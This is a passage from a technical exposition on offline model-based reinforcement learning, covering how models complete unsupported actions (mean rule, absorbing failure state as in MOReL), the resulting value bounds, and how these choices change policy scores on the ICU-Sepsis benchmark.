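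These results are now mainly of historical interest, as the first, in 2020, to show exact planning improving play across several Atari games. A more lasting advantage is that a designer can edit the model and solve it again without retraining. In a simulated room, Shrestha and colleagues disabled left turns by attaching a huge penalty to them. The new plan reached the goal by turning right and averaged 0.96, compared with 0.98 before. In another room, a short route to the goal ran between cones, with a 10-point penalty for hitting one. The ordinary plan usually took this route and averaged 0.42. Adding a 10% chance of a random action at each step made the planner choose a longer, safer route, which averaged 0.72. This change works only if the model can predict hitting a cone, so the recorded data must include at least one such collision.

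### The mean rule

The AI Clinician's successor benchmark, ICU-Sepsis, uses a simpler member of the same family. Its *mean rule* gives an unsupported action the average outcome of the supported actions in that state:

P(s′ | s, a) = (1/m) · Σ P̂(s′ | s, a′)

The sum is over the m supported actions a′. The mean rule uses outcomes from other actions in the same state, whereas a DAC-MDP uses outcomes from the same action in other states. In the ward example, with a count threshold of 20, the mean rule gives treatment c (0.5 + 0.6)/2 = 0.55.

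Choudhary and colleagues adopted the rule because much reinforcement-learning software requires every action to be available in every state, and they wanted to meet that requirement without giving the learner anything new to exploit. Choosing an unsupported action has the same effect as picking a supported one at random. By Alif and colleagues' count, the rule fills in 15,587 of the benchmark's 17,825 state-action pairs (87%) with averages.

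Alif and colleagues call any weighted average of this kind a *convex imputation*. They show that every policy can then be converted into one of equal value that uses only supported actions, by moving the probability of each unsupported action onto the supported ones in proportion to the weights. For example, "give everyone c" becomes "give half the patients a and the other half b", and both save 55% of deteriorating patients. An average can't exceed its highest component, so at least one best policy uses only supported actions. On the ward, the planner correctly chooses b.

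The mean rule removes the incentive to pick a rare action for its lucky results, but it describes the action's effects poorly. Under it, c looks better than a, so a policy that replaces a well-tested treatment with an almost untested one appears to improve. In a state with only one supported action, the rule predicts the same outcomes for every other action. If every normal dose of a drug saves 90% of patients, the rule predicts that a hundredfold overdose that nobody has given also saves 90%. Alif and colleagues prove that the rule gives an upper limit on a policy's true value if unsupported actions carry *no hidden benefit*, meaning that taking one is no better than the average that stands in for it. This condition can't be confirmed from the record, and if c really saves nine patients in ten, the estimate of 0.55 is too low.

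### Recent models that stay near the record

Newer methods usually require predictions to be close to recorded states rather than identical to them. Fang and colleagues use an *energy function*, a network that scores each combination of state, action and next state, giving low scores to transitions that resemble the recorded ones. A second network learns a compressed representation of the recorded next states. Training uses slightly altered versions of real next states as counterexamples, so the energy function learns to give near misses high scores. To predict, the program searches for a next state with low energy, first in the compressed representation and then in the full one. If even the best candidate scores above a threshold, the rollout ends there and no value is counted beyond that point.

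Fang and colleagues bound the gap between the learned policy and the best one with two terms. The first covers model errors within the supported region. The second is 2Rmax/(1 − γ) times the probability that the best policy ever takes an unsupported action, where Rmax is the largest reward for a step. With γ = 0.99, the second term equals two steps' maximum reward if the best policy takes an unsupported action in 1% of runs. If it does so in every run, the term equals 200 steps' maximum reward, which is twice the most that any policy could earn, so the bound guarantees nothing.

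Fang and colleagues' method averaged 80.8 on twelve D4RL tasks with simulated robots, compared with 80.0 for MOBILE, and scored higher on nine of them. MOBILE has no such boundary around recorded states, but even this small average gain is difficult to attribute to the boundary, because Fang and colleagues' method also penalises disagreement between several energy functions.

Kim and Sreenath (2026), in *In-Distribution Imagination for Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning*, argue that checking single steps is not enough, because a series of plausible steps can add up to an implausible history. Their method, IDI, compares the last few steps of each rollout with recorded segments of the same length. A network converts each segment into a point, and IDI measures the average distance from the rollout's point to the nearest recorded points. If this distance exceeds a threshold after a new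 step, IDI discards the step and stops the rollout. The threshold is based on the distances between recorded segments.

Kim and Sreenath trained on 100 of the 1,000 episodes in each of three D4RL datasets. On the half-cheetah, IDI raised the score from about 67 to 88, close to the 93 that the same learner reached with all the data. IDI kept 55% to 70% of the simulated steps, and accepted rollouts were short, averaging from 3.7 steps on the walker to 6.2 on the half-cheetah.

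They also report that IDI's distance had a correlation of 0.94 with the actual prediction error, against 0.31 for disagreement within an ensemble. They plot averages for each step of the rollout, and both distance and error grow steadily over the ten steps, so a simple step counter might correlate almost as well. In a second test, they checked how often each measure gave a high-error rollout a worse score than a low-error one. IDI's distance did so 91% of the time and disagreement 63%, where guessing would give 50%.

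Fang and colleagues count no reward after a rollout ends, which is pessimistic if rewards are never negative. When a rollout ends in IDI, the learner still uses its estimate of the value of the last accepted state. IDI therefore does not penalise leaving the supported region. Its caution comes from a separate part of the training, which keeps the policy near the recorded behaviour.

### Why restricting outcomes is not pessimism

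Jong and Stone used averagers to encourage exploration rather than caution. Their program could try actions and learn from the results, so wherever the record had too few similar cases, the model predicted an artificial state with the highest possible value. Limiting the outcomes that a model can predict does not determine how much value to give the uncertain ones.

Treatment c shows the problem. Both recorded patients recovered, so a planner that assumes the worst recorded outcome of each treatment still gives c a value of 1:

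| Value for a deteriorating patient | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded frequencies | 0.50 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Mean rule, threshold 20 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Worst recorded outcome | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

Assuming the worst recorded outcome makes matters worse here, because it penalises the treatments doctors have tested most. Treatments a and b drop to 0 because so many patients received them that some died.

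The distance cost doesn't help either if k is 1 or 2, because c's neighbours are exact matches and c keeps its value of 1 however large C is. If k is 3, the third neighbour is infinitely far away, and any positive C rules c out. IDI would also accept "c, then recovery", because that segment is in the record.

On the ward, death is at least a possible outcome of other treatments, but many safety-critical records contain no example of the worst outcome, often because the people who made them were careful. If a safety driver always took over before a test lorry left the road, the log contains no crashes, so no weighted mixture of its next states can contain one. A DAC-MDP built from this log would predict that a violent swerve at high speed leaves the lorry in some recorded position, perhaps in the car park where someone once turned the wheel that far. The distance cost would lower the value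 of swerving, but the predicted probability of a crash would still be 0. Every policy would therefore meet a requirement that this probability stay below one in a million. To represent the crash, the model needs a next state from outside the record, such as an artificial failure state that follows every unsupported action.

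## Adding an absorbing failure state

The *terminate rule* adds one artificial state to the model, an *absorbing failure state*, and sends every action unsupported by the lorry's log there. This state has the worst possible value, and no action leads out of it. The model used to predict that the lorry would arrive safely in the car park after a violent swerve at high speed. It now predicts failure with probability 1, so a policy that swerves this way no longer meets the limit of one in a million.

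On the ward, death already has the lowest possible value, 0, so the failure state gets the same value. With a count threshold of 20, treatment c falls from 1.0 to 0, while a and b stay at 0.5 and 0.6. The planner picks b, as it does under the mean rule, but the terminate rule ranks c last, while the mean rule ranks it above a.

### MOReL's pessimistic model

Kidambi and colleagues built MOReL around this rule, and *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still calls it the canonical method of its type. The procedure has four steps:

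1. Fit a world model P̂ to the record.
2. Build a detector that marks each state-action pair as supported or unsupported.
3. Add a state called HALT and change the model's transitions and rewards around it.
4. Run any planner in the changed model, if desired starting from a policy that imitates the recorded behaviour.

The third step changes the model as follows:

- **Transitions:** if (s, a) is unsupported, or if s is HALT, the next state is HALT with probability 1. Otherwise the model predicts P̂(s′ | s, a) as before.
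- **Rewards:** each step in HALT pays −κ. Every other step pays its usual reward.

Since HALT pays −κ for ever, its value is −κ/(1 − γ). With κ = 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, that is −100. (In their prose, Kidambi and colleagues attach the −κ to the unsupported pair itself. In their formula the unsupported action still earns its ordinary reward, and the penalty starts one step later.)

MOReL's implementation simplifies this. When disagreement within its ensemble exceeds the threshold, it ends the rollout and adds a single large negative reward. No value is estimated beyond that point, so none can be overestimated. In *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, Ni, Derman and colleagues (2026) credit this stopping rule with letting MOReL use rollouts of up to 500 steps, while related methods stop after about five.

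### How the low value spreads

The Bellman equation carries the low value of HALT back to earlier states, just as it did with the inflated value of c. Take a policy that earns 0.5 at every step, which is worth 50 at a discount factor of 0.99. If the policy takes an unsupported action at 1% of its steps, its value V in the pessimistic model satisfies

V = 0.5 + 0.99 · (0.99 · V + 0.01 · (−100))

which gives V = −24.6. An occasional unsupported action is enough to turn a good policy into a bad one, because the chance of reaching HALT within a hundred steps is 63%.

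Low values can also rule out actions that the record supports well. Suppose the ward has another treatment, d, which doctors gave to 100 deteriorating patients. Half recovered at once and half became Critical. The hospital transfers critical patients to another hospital, so its record holds no treatments for them. Every action in Critical is therefore unsupported, which makes Critical worth 0 and d worth 0.5. The planner prefers b, which is worth 0.6. If the other hospital saves 60% of critical patients, d saves 80% overall, and the planner has rejected the best treatment on the ward because the record omits what happens after the transfer.

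The planner therefore learns to avoid states where no action is supported, then actions that often lead to those states, then states where only such actions are available. Inside the supported region, the rule does not restrict the policy further. Kidambi and colleagues consider this an advantage over methods that tie the policy directly to the recorded behaviour, which they regard as overly conservative. A MOReL policy can depart from the doctors' habits at every step, as long as the model can predict the result of each departure.

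### The value theorem

Kidambi and colleagues prove that a policy's value in the pessimistic model cannot be much higher than its real value, although it can be much lower. Let Rmax be the largest size of a reward, positive or negative, and set κ = Rmax. Then for every policy π,

V_pess(π) ≤ V_real(π) + S + M

V_pess(π) ≥ V_real(π) − S − M − U

The three terms are:

- **S = 2Rmax/(1 − γ) · TV(ρ̂₀, ρ₀)** is the error from starting in the wrong place. ρ₀ is the real distribution of starting states, ρ̂₀ is the estimated one, and TV is again the total variation distance.
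- **M = 2γRmax/(1 − γ)² · α** is the error from the model's predictions for supported pairs, where α is the largest share of probability that the detector lets the model misplace.
- **U = 2Rmax/(1 − γ) · E[γ^T]** is the price of pessimism. T is the number of steps before the policy first takes an unsupported action in the real world, and it is infinite if the policy never does.

The proof compares both worlds with a hypothetical third one, which has the real dynamics for supported pairs and sends all others to HALT. This third world differs from the pessimistic model only by the errors S and M. It matches the real world exactly until the first unsupported action. From then on, the reward at each step is −Rmax in HALT and between −Rmax and Rmax in the real world. The return in the real world is therefore at least as high, which is why U is missing from the upper limit, and it is higher by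 at most 2Rmax/(1 − γ).

Discounting reduces U when the unsupported action comes late. With rewards between −1 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, values range from −100 to 100, and U takes these values:

| First unsupported action | γ^T | U |
|---|---|---|
| At once | 1 | 200 |
| After 100 steps | 0.37 | 73 |
| After 500 steps | 0.007 | 1.3 |
| Never | 0 | 0 |

If only one run in ten meets an unsupported pair, the figures are a tenth as large. The term counts only the first encounter, however long the policy stays at unsupported pairs afterwards. Kidambi and colleagues also give a cruder version based on the share of time spent at unsupported pairs. For a policy that reaches unsupported pairs after 100 steps and stays there, the cruder version comes to 7,320 instead of 73.

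A second result is that the policy the planner returns falls short of the best possible policy by at most 2S + 2M, plus any error by the planner, plus U calculated for the best policy. So the planner loses little if the record supports what the best policy does, even if the record is empty everywhere else. The guarantee in the paper that a hospital would probably want most is a similar comparison with the behaviour policy, which applies to problems with finitely many states. Given enough data, every pair that the behaviour policy visits becomes supported, so its own U is 0 and the learned policy does at least as well as the people in the record, up to errors that shrink as the record grows.

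### How loose the bound is

The model-error term M makes it hard to use these results as a certificate. With the same rewards and discount factor, and a model that misplaces at most 1% of the probability at supported pairs,

M = 2 × 0.99 × 0.01 / 0.01² = 198

in a range of values only 200 wide. No policy can do worse than −100, so a predicted value carries information about real performance only if it exceeds 98, and the highest possible value is 100. The limit on the planner's loss contains 2M, or 396, which is nearly twice the largest loss there could be.

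Part of this comes from the last line of the proof, which overcounts in the way Lobel and Parr found in the simulation lemma. The line before it has the exact expression, which gives 99.5 with these numbers, better but still half the range.

Lowering M by improving the model takes a lot of data. To bring M down to 10, α would have to be about 0.0005. By the Hoeffding calculation used for the ward, that requires some seven million patients for each treatment in each state, even with only two possible outcomes. M also increases when the designer gives more weight to distant events. A designer who cares about a crash 500 steps ahead nearly as much as an immediate one might choose a discount factor of 0.999, which raises M to 19,980 where the range is 2,000.

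The pessimistic model did far better in experiments than its theorem guarantees. Kidambi and colleagues trained policies on records from four simulated robots and plotted each policy's predicted value against its real performance. The two rose together, and the prediction never exceeded the real result by much. Planning in the same kind of model without HALT at first reached scores comparable to those of the model-free methods of the day. After a few hundred updates, performance on the hopper, half-cheetah and walker often fell quickly, which is consistent with the planner exploiting the model's errors. With HALT, performance kept rising or stayed level.

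MOReL's performance still depended heavily on the quality of the data. On the ant, a four-legged robot, it scored 3,663 when trained on data from a half-trained policy that itself scored about 1,240, and 1,001 when trained on the same amount of random data.

MOReL averaged 64.4 on twelve D4RL tasks in 2020, while its closest rival averaged 54.9. Recent methods average around 80 on tasks with the same names, but the gap is hard to interpret because the same method can score very differently from one comparison to another. MOPO, a penalty method, averages 36.6 in the 2020 comparison and 70.3 in the one Fang and colleagues published in 2026.

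### Losses that no method can avoid

Some of the loss comes from the dataset and would remain under any completion rule. Kidambi and colleagues show this with a chain of states that pays a reward only at the far end. The dataset contains the correct action for the first state, a wrong one for the second, and nothing about the states between the second and the last. Any algorithm has to guess its way along the chain, and the expected time to get through grows exponentially with the chain's length. The unavoidable loss in this example matches, up to a logarithmic factor, the version of MOReL's bound based on time spent at unsupported state-action pairs.

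Yin and Wang (2021), in *Towards Instance-Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism*, wanted a limit that stays meaningful whatever the behaviour policy did, even for what they call a clumsy doctor who uses one treatment all the time. They consider problems with finitely many states, H steps and rewards between 0 and 1. Any pair that never occurs in the record leads to an absorbing state that pays 0. They prove that, with high probability,

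loss ≤ Σ d†(h) + terms that shrink as the record grows

Here d†(h) is the probability of being in the absorbing state at step h when following the best policy in the changed world. The sum is the expected number of steps whose reward the planner must count as lost. If the best policy takes an unrecorded action at step 61 of 100 in one run out of ten, the sum is 0.1 × 40 = 4, out of a possible 100. The sum is at most H, and it is 0 when the record covers everything the best policy does.

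Yin and Wang argue that bounds like MOReL's can be of a larger order than the biggest possible loss. The arithmetic above supports this criticism for the model-error term and the cruder version of U, but not for the original U, which never exceeds the full range of values.

Their own result is "assumption-free" only about which pairs the behaviour policy covers. It still requires enough episodes to observe every pair that policy ever visits. If the doctors make some choice in one stay out of 10,000, the theorem requires at least tens of thousands of stays. It also treats a pair as supported after one occurrence, so treatment c would count as supported. Yin and Wang handle rarely observed pairs separately, by subtracting a penalty that depends on the count.

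A large enough penalty can replace the absorbing state. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assigns unseen state-action pairs a uniform distribution over next states, only to keep the model valid, and adds caution by lowering the value estimates. Yin and Wang's basic algorithm does the same. For an unseen pair, it subtracts at least the largest possible total reward and then raises any negative result to 0, so the pair gets the same value as under the terminate rule.

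### What failure should be worth

Zero is a safe value for failure on the ward and in Yin and Wang's theorem because neither has negative rewards. Many control tasks, however, penalize time or energy use. If every step gives a reward of −1 and the discount factor is 0.99, a machine that runs forever has a value of −100. A failure state with a value of 0 then has the highest value in the model, so the planner will favor unsupported actions that lead to it.

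The same thing can happen in a task with a goal. Suppose a delivery robot pays 1 per step until it arrives, and a well-recorded route takes 30 steps. The planner compares that route with an unsupported action on the first step:

| Reward per step in HALT | Value of HALT | Recorded route | Unsupported action | Planner's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −26 | −1 | Unsupported action |
| −0.2 | −20 | −26 | −20.8 | Unsupported action |
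| −1 | −100 | −26 | −100 | Recorded route |

HALT has to be at least as bad as anything that can really happen, so the theorem sets κ to Rmax. The middle row shows that a negative value alone is not enough. In a task that never ends, adding the same constant to every reward normally does not change which policy is best. But when a failure state is fixed at 0, the constant can determine whether the planner avoids failure or seeks it.

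MOReL's implementation differs from its theory here. It ends the rollout with a single penalty, equal to the lowest reward in the data minus an offset. Kidambi and colleagues considered offsets of 30, 50, 100 and 200, and used 50 for the hopper and 100 for the ant. These robots are rewarded for moving forward, so ending a rollout also deprives them of later rewards. For the machine that receives a reward of −1 per step forever, an offset of 50 would make the penalty −51, so failing would still be better than continuing to run, which has a value of −100.

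Fang and colleagues' energy-based method, MC-ETM, ends unsupported rollouts without any penalty, which amounts to a failure state worth 0. They state that ending a rollout this way never raises a policy's value. That is true if rewards are never negative, but their set-up allows rewards down to −Rmax. In one D4RL dataset, which records random movements of the half-cheetah, the average episode scored −303 and the best −0.1 (table in *Offline Learning for Planning*, Angelotti, Drougard and Chanel, 2020). An immediate ending worth 0 would beat every episode in that dataset.

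MC-ETM nevertheless scored highest of nine methods on this task, probably because running well earns positive rewards, which makes it better than stopping. The program also keeps the estimated value of every next state at or above 0, so no supported state can be valued below the failure state. In a task with only negative rewards, however, this floor would set the value of every next state to 0. The delivery robot would then value both the recorded route and the unsupported action at −1 and have no reason to prefer either.

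Fang and colleagues also tested how much the ending contributes, on one dataset for each of three robots:

| Simulated robot | Full method | Without the ending | Without the penalty for disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 107.0 | 93.5 | 69.3 |
| Walker | 92.7 | 89.5 | 66.0 |
| Half-cheetah | 76.9 | 73.6 | 54.9 |

Ending unsupported rollouts helps on all three, but the separate penalty for disagreement between models helps more. Fang and colleagues explain that ending rollouts does not catch every unsupported step, and that the policy keeps exploiting errors in regions where the model is uncertain. The experiment doesn't show whether assigning the worst value when a rollout ends, as MOReL does, would have reduced the need for the penalty.

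A failure value can also be too severe. With κ = 100, HALT in the examples above would be worth −10,000, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of reaching it would lower the expected value by about 10 points, a tenth of the best possible value. Angelotti and colleagues object more generally that a very large penalty gives a lower bound on performance that always holds but is of little use. If every penalised reward is negative while every real reward is positive, the policy with the best penalised value may be no better than chance.

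### Unknown outcomes and real failures

Giving an unknown outcome the value of death is a planning device. It doesn't mean that the patient will die, and a model that uses one state for both loses this distinction. With two separate states, the ward's model makes these predictions for a patient who starts out Stable:

| Treatment if the patient deteriorates | Recovers | Dies | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
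| b | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0 |
| c | 0.80 | 0 | 0.20 |

With a single failure state, the model would give a failure probability of 0.08 for treatment b and 0.20 for treatment c. The first is mortality estimated from 40 patients, but the second is the probability that a patient ends up in a situation the record doesn't cover. Mortality under c could be anywhere from 0 to 0.20, and if c saves three in ten of the patients in that situation, it is 0.14. A hospital can reduce the unknown share by collecting data or asking a specialist, but neither will make treatment b save more patients.

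For the lorry, the probabilities of "crash" and "unknown" add up to an upper limit on the risk of a crash, as long as the model is right about supported actions. The failure state replaces the outcomes of rare actions but doesn't account for rare outcomes of common actions, which a count threshold also misses.

Records also end for reasons unrelated to failure. Ni and colleagues distinguish *termination*, after which there are no further rewards, from *truncation*, where the process continues but the data stop, for instance at a time limit. A transfer to another hospital is a truncation, and a program that treats it as a termination, like death, will assign no further reward and so count every transferred patient as dead.

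Separate states can have separate values, which the designer has to order sensibly. *Reinforcement Learning Foundation Models Should Already Be A Thing* (2026) tests a pessimistic planner as a baseline. The planner gives state-action pairs that never appear in the data the lowest value the reward scale allows, and gives recorded endings a future value of 0 because nothing follows them. One test is FrozenLake, a small grid game in which the player must reach a goal without falling through a hole in the ice. Falling in ends the game with no further penalty, so the planner ranks stepping into a known hole above stepping onto unknown ice.

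This hardly matters in a game, but in a hospital the same values would make the planner prefer certain death to an untested treatment. Giving real catastrophes a value as low as the unknown fixes this, as in the ward example, where both are worth 0. The planner then has no reason to choose a known disaster over an uncertain outcome.

FrozenLake also shows a drawback of pessimism when the data has poor coverage. The data came from random moves, which rarely got past the holes, so the goal appeared only a handful of times in thousands of steps. This limited how well the baseline could perform.

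### R-MAX, the optimistic mirror image

MOReL's division of the world into known and unknown pairs comes from research on exploration, where it serves the opposite purpose. Kidambi and colleagues name R-MAX, published by Brafman and Tennenholtz in the early 2000s, as one of the first algorithms to use it. R-MAX also sends every insufficiently tried action to an artificial absorbing state, but that state gives the highest possible reward, so the planner favors those actions. Either the action turns out to be good, or the program collects enough data to drop the optimistic assumption. Jong and Stone used the same device in their averager.

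On the ward, with a threshold of 20, R-MAX would assign c a value of 1 and give it to the next 18 deteriorating patients before switching. If c saves three in ten, about five more of those patients would die than if they had received treatment b.

An offline planner with R-MAX's rule would never switch, because it cannot collect new data. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore describes pessimism as the inverse of optimism, because online methods raise uncertain values so that the program collects the missing data, while offline methods lower them when it cannot. The pessimistic mistake is just as permanent. If c saves nine in ten, a planner with the terminate rule will still avoid it as long as it uses the same record.

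### Value methods that imply the same rule

Many offline methods have no world model and thus nowhere to put a failure state. Ni and colleagues prove that a large group of them behaves as if there were one. These methods update values using only actions that the record contains:

Q(s, a) ← r + γ · max Q(s′, a′), over actions a′ recorded in s′

Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. When s′ ends the episode, the second term drops out. According to Ni and colleagues, the group includes BCQ, BEAR and IQL. BEAR keeps the policy within the range of actions that the behaviour policy took, and IQL never evaluates an unrecorded action during training.

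The proof uses an imaginary world in which recorded state-action pairs behave as they did in the record. Every other pair gives the lowest reward, −Rmax, and leads to an absorbing state that gives −Rmax at every step. The absorbing state has value −Rmax/(1 − γ), and so does any unrecorded action, because −Rmax + γ · (−Rmax/(1 − γ)) = −Rmax/(1 − γ). No value can be lower, so in any state with recorded actions, at least one of them is a best action. Taking the maximum over all actions therefore gives the same result as taking it over recorded actions only, and the update above is the ordinary Bellman equation for this world. If the updates converge, they converge to the solution a planner would find there.

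The equivalence holds for exact values and an exact list of recorded actions. Neural network implementations only approximate both. BCQ, for example, trains a second network to generate actions similar to the recorded ones, but it may generate actions that were never recorded.

MOReL is more permissive than the value methods in one respect, because its detector can accept a pair that never occurred if the networks' predictions for it agree. It can also be stricter, because the value methods implicitly count a pair as supported after a single occurrence. On the ward, the value methods therefore value treatment c at 1.0 and recommend it for every patient.

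## What the choice between the two rules changes: the sepsis benchmark

On the ward, the planner chooses treatment b under both the mean rule and the terminate rule. But the two rules assign different values to any policy that sometimes uses c, which matters when comparing finished policies rather than just finding the best one. The ICU-Sepsis benchmark, which uses the mean rule by default, shows how large the difference can be.

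### From hospital records to a benchmark

The MIMIC-III database covers more than 40,000 intensive-care patients from 2001 to 2012. Choudhary and colleagues took the records of about 17,000 of them who had sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the organs, and divided each stay into four-hour blocks. They described the patient's condition in each block by 47 features, such as vital signs and laboratory results, and used a clustering algorithm to group similar conditions into states.

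Removing the states in which no treatment passed the count threshold left 713 live states, plus states for survival, death and the end of the episode. The 25 actions combine five dose levels of intravenous fluid with five of vasopressors, which raise blood pressure. A policy earns 1 if the patient is alive after 90 days and 0 otherwise, with no discounting, so its value is the probability of survival.

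The record supports only 2,238 pairs of a live state and an action, or about three actions per state, and the mean rule fills in the rest. Choudhary and colleagues considered making unsupported actions lead to death but decided against it, because they did not want to invent deaths that nobody had observed and expected such deaths to distort comparisons between learning algorithms. An algorithm's score would rise steeply at first just because it had learned to avoid unsupported actions, which would hide how well it chose among the supported ones. They regard unsupported actions as unavailable and publish a list of the supported ones for software that can use it.

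This is a good argument for a benchmark that only compares learning algorithms, because the benchmark's transitions are then correct by definition. Choudhary and colleagues also warn against using the benchmark to guide medical practice. The completion rule becomes a problem when people treat a policy's score as evidence about the policy itself. Researchers still use the benchmark to study evaluation. *Prior-Data Fitted Networks for In-Context Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026), for example, generates simulated treatment logs from it to test methods for estimating a policy's value.

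### Two scores for the same policy

The benchmark's software also offers the terminate rule, so Alif and colleagues could score the same policies under both rules. The table shows five of their 19 policies. BCQ appears with and without a filter that blocks every unsupported action.

| Policy | Stays with at least one unsupported action | Survival, terminate rule | Survival, mean rule | Highest possible survival |
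|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best supported policy | 0% | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| BCQ with filter | 0% | 0.803 | 0.803 | 0.803 |
| BCQ without filter | 13% | 0.705 | 0.802 | 0.838 |
| Clinicians | 48% | 0.416 | 0.782 | 0.892 |
| Random doses | 99% | 0.008 | 0.780 | 0.997 |

The last column gives the highest survival that any completion of the unsupported actions would allow.

Choosing doses at random does about as well as the clinicians' treatment under the mean rule. Most random choices are unsupported, and the rule replaces each with a random choice among the few treatments that clinicians often used in that state. The same policy kills more than 99% of patients under the terminate rule.

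The clinicians' score nearly halves because rare decisions add up over a stay. Only 12% of their decisions are unsupported, but almost half of all stays include at least one, and the terminate rule counts each of those patients as dead. In the record, 77% of patients survived. The clinicians' policy is the only case that needs no completion rule, because its survivors can be counted directly. The interval from 0.416 to 0.892 is so wide because the benchmark discards what happened after rare treatments.

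The choice of rule can also affect results that are computed exactly. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) applies a model checker, a program that computes exact probabilities in a given model, to ICU-Sepsis. It reports "hard bounds" of 0.633 and 0.8751 on the survival rate that any policy can achieve. The lower bound depends on the mean rule. Under the terminate rule, the worst policy's survival rate is at most 0.008, because random doses already do that badly. The upper bound is the same under both rules, although other ways of completing the model would allow a survival rate as high as 0.997.

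### Why the best supported policy wins under both rules

A policy that never takes an unsupported action has the same value under every completion rule, because it never reaches the part of the model that the rule fills in. The best of these policies therefore scores 0.875 in every column of the table. Alif and colleagues prove that no other policy can beat it under either of the two standard rules.

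Supported actions are enough to achieve the best result under either rule. Under the mean rule, every policy has an equivalent that uses only supported actions. Under the terminate rule, an unsupported action leads to the worst possible outcome, so replacing it with any supported action can't make the policy worse.

For this reason, the benchmark can't measure what a hospital loses by refusing rare treatments. Alif and colleagues measured this loss in their sepsis simulator, where death scores −1, discharge scores +1 and the best policy is worth 0.437. When the simulated doctors rarely gave vasopressors, keeping to supported actions lowered the best achievable value by 0.117. When the doctors withheld antibiotics, the loss was 0.50. A benchmark built from the same doctors' records would show no loss under either rule.

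The mean rule can also weaken a safety filter. Gross trained a policy with a filter that replaced any action the model rated worse than the best one. In a state with only one supported action, the mean rule gives all 25 actions the same predicted outcomes, so the filter replaces none of them. A policy could then choose a dose that doctors had rarely used in that state and still reach the benchmark's maximum of 0.8751.

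### The bracketing theorem

Since the record can't determine which completion is right, Alif and colleagues ask what it implies about a policy under all of them. Their *bracketing theorem* places the policy's true value V between its values under the two rules:

V_term(π) ≤ V_true(π) ≤ V_mean(π)

The lower bound always holds. The upper bound requires that taking an unsupported action and then continuing with the policy is no better than the average that replaces it. The theorem assumes that the model is right about supported pairs, that all rewards come at the end of an episode, and that the failure state is at least as bad as any real outcome.

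The proof compares two worlds, 0 and 1, that agree about supported actions and differ only in how they complete the others. The difference in a policy's value between them is

V₀(π) − V₁(π) = Σ μ₁(s) · π(a | s) · [ U₀(s, a) − U₁(s, a) ]

The sum covers only unsupported pairs. μ₁(s) is the expected number of visits to state s in world 1, and π(a | s) is the probability that the policy takes action a in that state. U₀ and U₁ are the expected values of the next state under the predictions of world 0 and world 1, respectively. Both use the state values from world 0.

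For the lower bound, let world 0 be the real world and world 1 the model with the terminate rule. Every unsupported action in world 1 leads to the worst outcome, so no term in the sum can be negative. For the upper bound, let world 0 be the model with the mean rule and world 1 the real world. "No hidden benefit" is exactly the condition that keeps each bracket from being negative.

Suppose c really saves three in ten patients on the ward. For a patient who starts Stable, the policy that gives c then has a real value of 0.86, compared with 0.80 under the terminate rule and 0.91 under the mean rule. Such a patient reaches Deteriorating with probability 0.2, so the terminate rule underestimates the value by 0.2 × (0.3 − 0) = 0.06 and the mean rule overestimates it by 0.2 × (0.55 − 0.3) = 0.05.

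In clinical terms, the condition holds if a rare treatment works like the common ones but carries some extra risk of death. This is plausible when doctors avoid a treatment because they know it is dangerous, but less plausible when the treatment is rare because it was new or expensive. The record shows how often each treatment was given but not why it was common or rare, so it isn't enough to determine whether the condition holds.

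Alif and colleagues also prove that every value in the interval is possible. A completion that follows the mean rule with some probability, and otherwise sends the patient to death, can produce any value between the two ends. No further analysis of the supported transitions can therefore narrow the interval without another assumption. If hidden benefit is possible, the upper limit rises to

V_max(π) = V_term(π) + p · (best outcome − worst outcome)

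where p is the probability that the policy takes at least one unsupported action before the episode ends. For the clinicians on ICU-Sepsis, this gives 0.416 + 0.476 × 1 = 0.892.

Other assumptions can also narrow the range. *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* (Khan, Saveski and Ugander, 2023) assumes that similar cases have similar expected outcomes, and computes the highest and lowest policy values consistent with that. Suppose b and c were doses of 10 and 12 units of the same drug, and survival could change by at most 0.05 per unit. If b saves 60%, then c saves between 50% and 70%, and the policy that gives c is worth between 0.90 and 0.94 instead of between 0.80 and 1.00. The figure of 0.05 still has to be justified, and the narrower range doesn't show whether c is better than b, because it includes 0.92, the value of the policy that gives b.

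### Certified comparisons

A comparison between two policies is *certified* if the first policy's lower bound is higher than the second's upper bound. Alif and colleagues distinguish claims that require assuming no hidden benefit from claims that hold under every completion. The assumption concerns only the losing policy, since the comparison already uses the winner's lowest possible value.

For patients who start Stable on the ward, the bounds are:

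| Treatment if the patient deteriorates | Terminate rule | Mean rule | No assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| b | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| c | 0.80 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| The doctors' mixture | 0.907 | 0.909 | 0.911 |

Policy b beats the doctors' mixture without any assumption. The doctors gave c to only two of 92 deteriorating patients, so even if c were a perfect cure, their score could not exceed 0.911. However, b is certified to beat c only if c has no hidden benefit. In that case b's 0.92 exceeds c's 0.91, but otherwise c could score as high as 1.00.

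The *breakdown value* κ* measures how much hidden benefit a claim can tolerate. For a claim that π₁ beats π₂, it is

κ* = [ V_term(π₁) − V_mean(π₂) ] / [ V_max(π₂) − V_mean(π₂) ]

with 1 as the highest possible value. For b against c, it is (0.92 − 0.91) / (1.00 − 0.91), or about 0.11. The claim holds until c's hidden benefit reaches 11% of the largest amount possible.

At that point, c saves 60% of deteriorating patients, the same as b. The assumption of no hidden benefit is slightly stricter, since it holds only if c saves at most 55%. Both patients who received c recovered, but this is weak evidence against the assumption because it would happen 30% of the time at a true survival rate of 55%. Those two recoveries do not affect the certificate, because the threshold of 20 excludes them.

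### How many comparisons survive on ICU-Sepsis

Alif and colleagues generated 50 sets of 10,000 simulated stays from the benchmark. On each set, they trained 50 policies using 20 methods and their variants. They could certify 72.9% of all comparisons if they assumed no hidden benefit, and 53.5% without that assumption.

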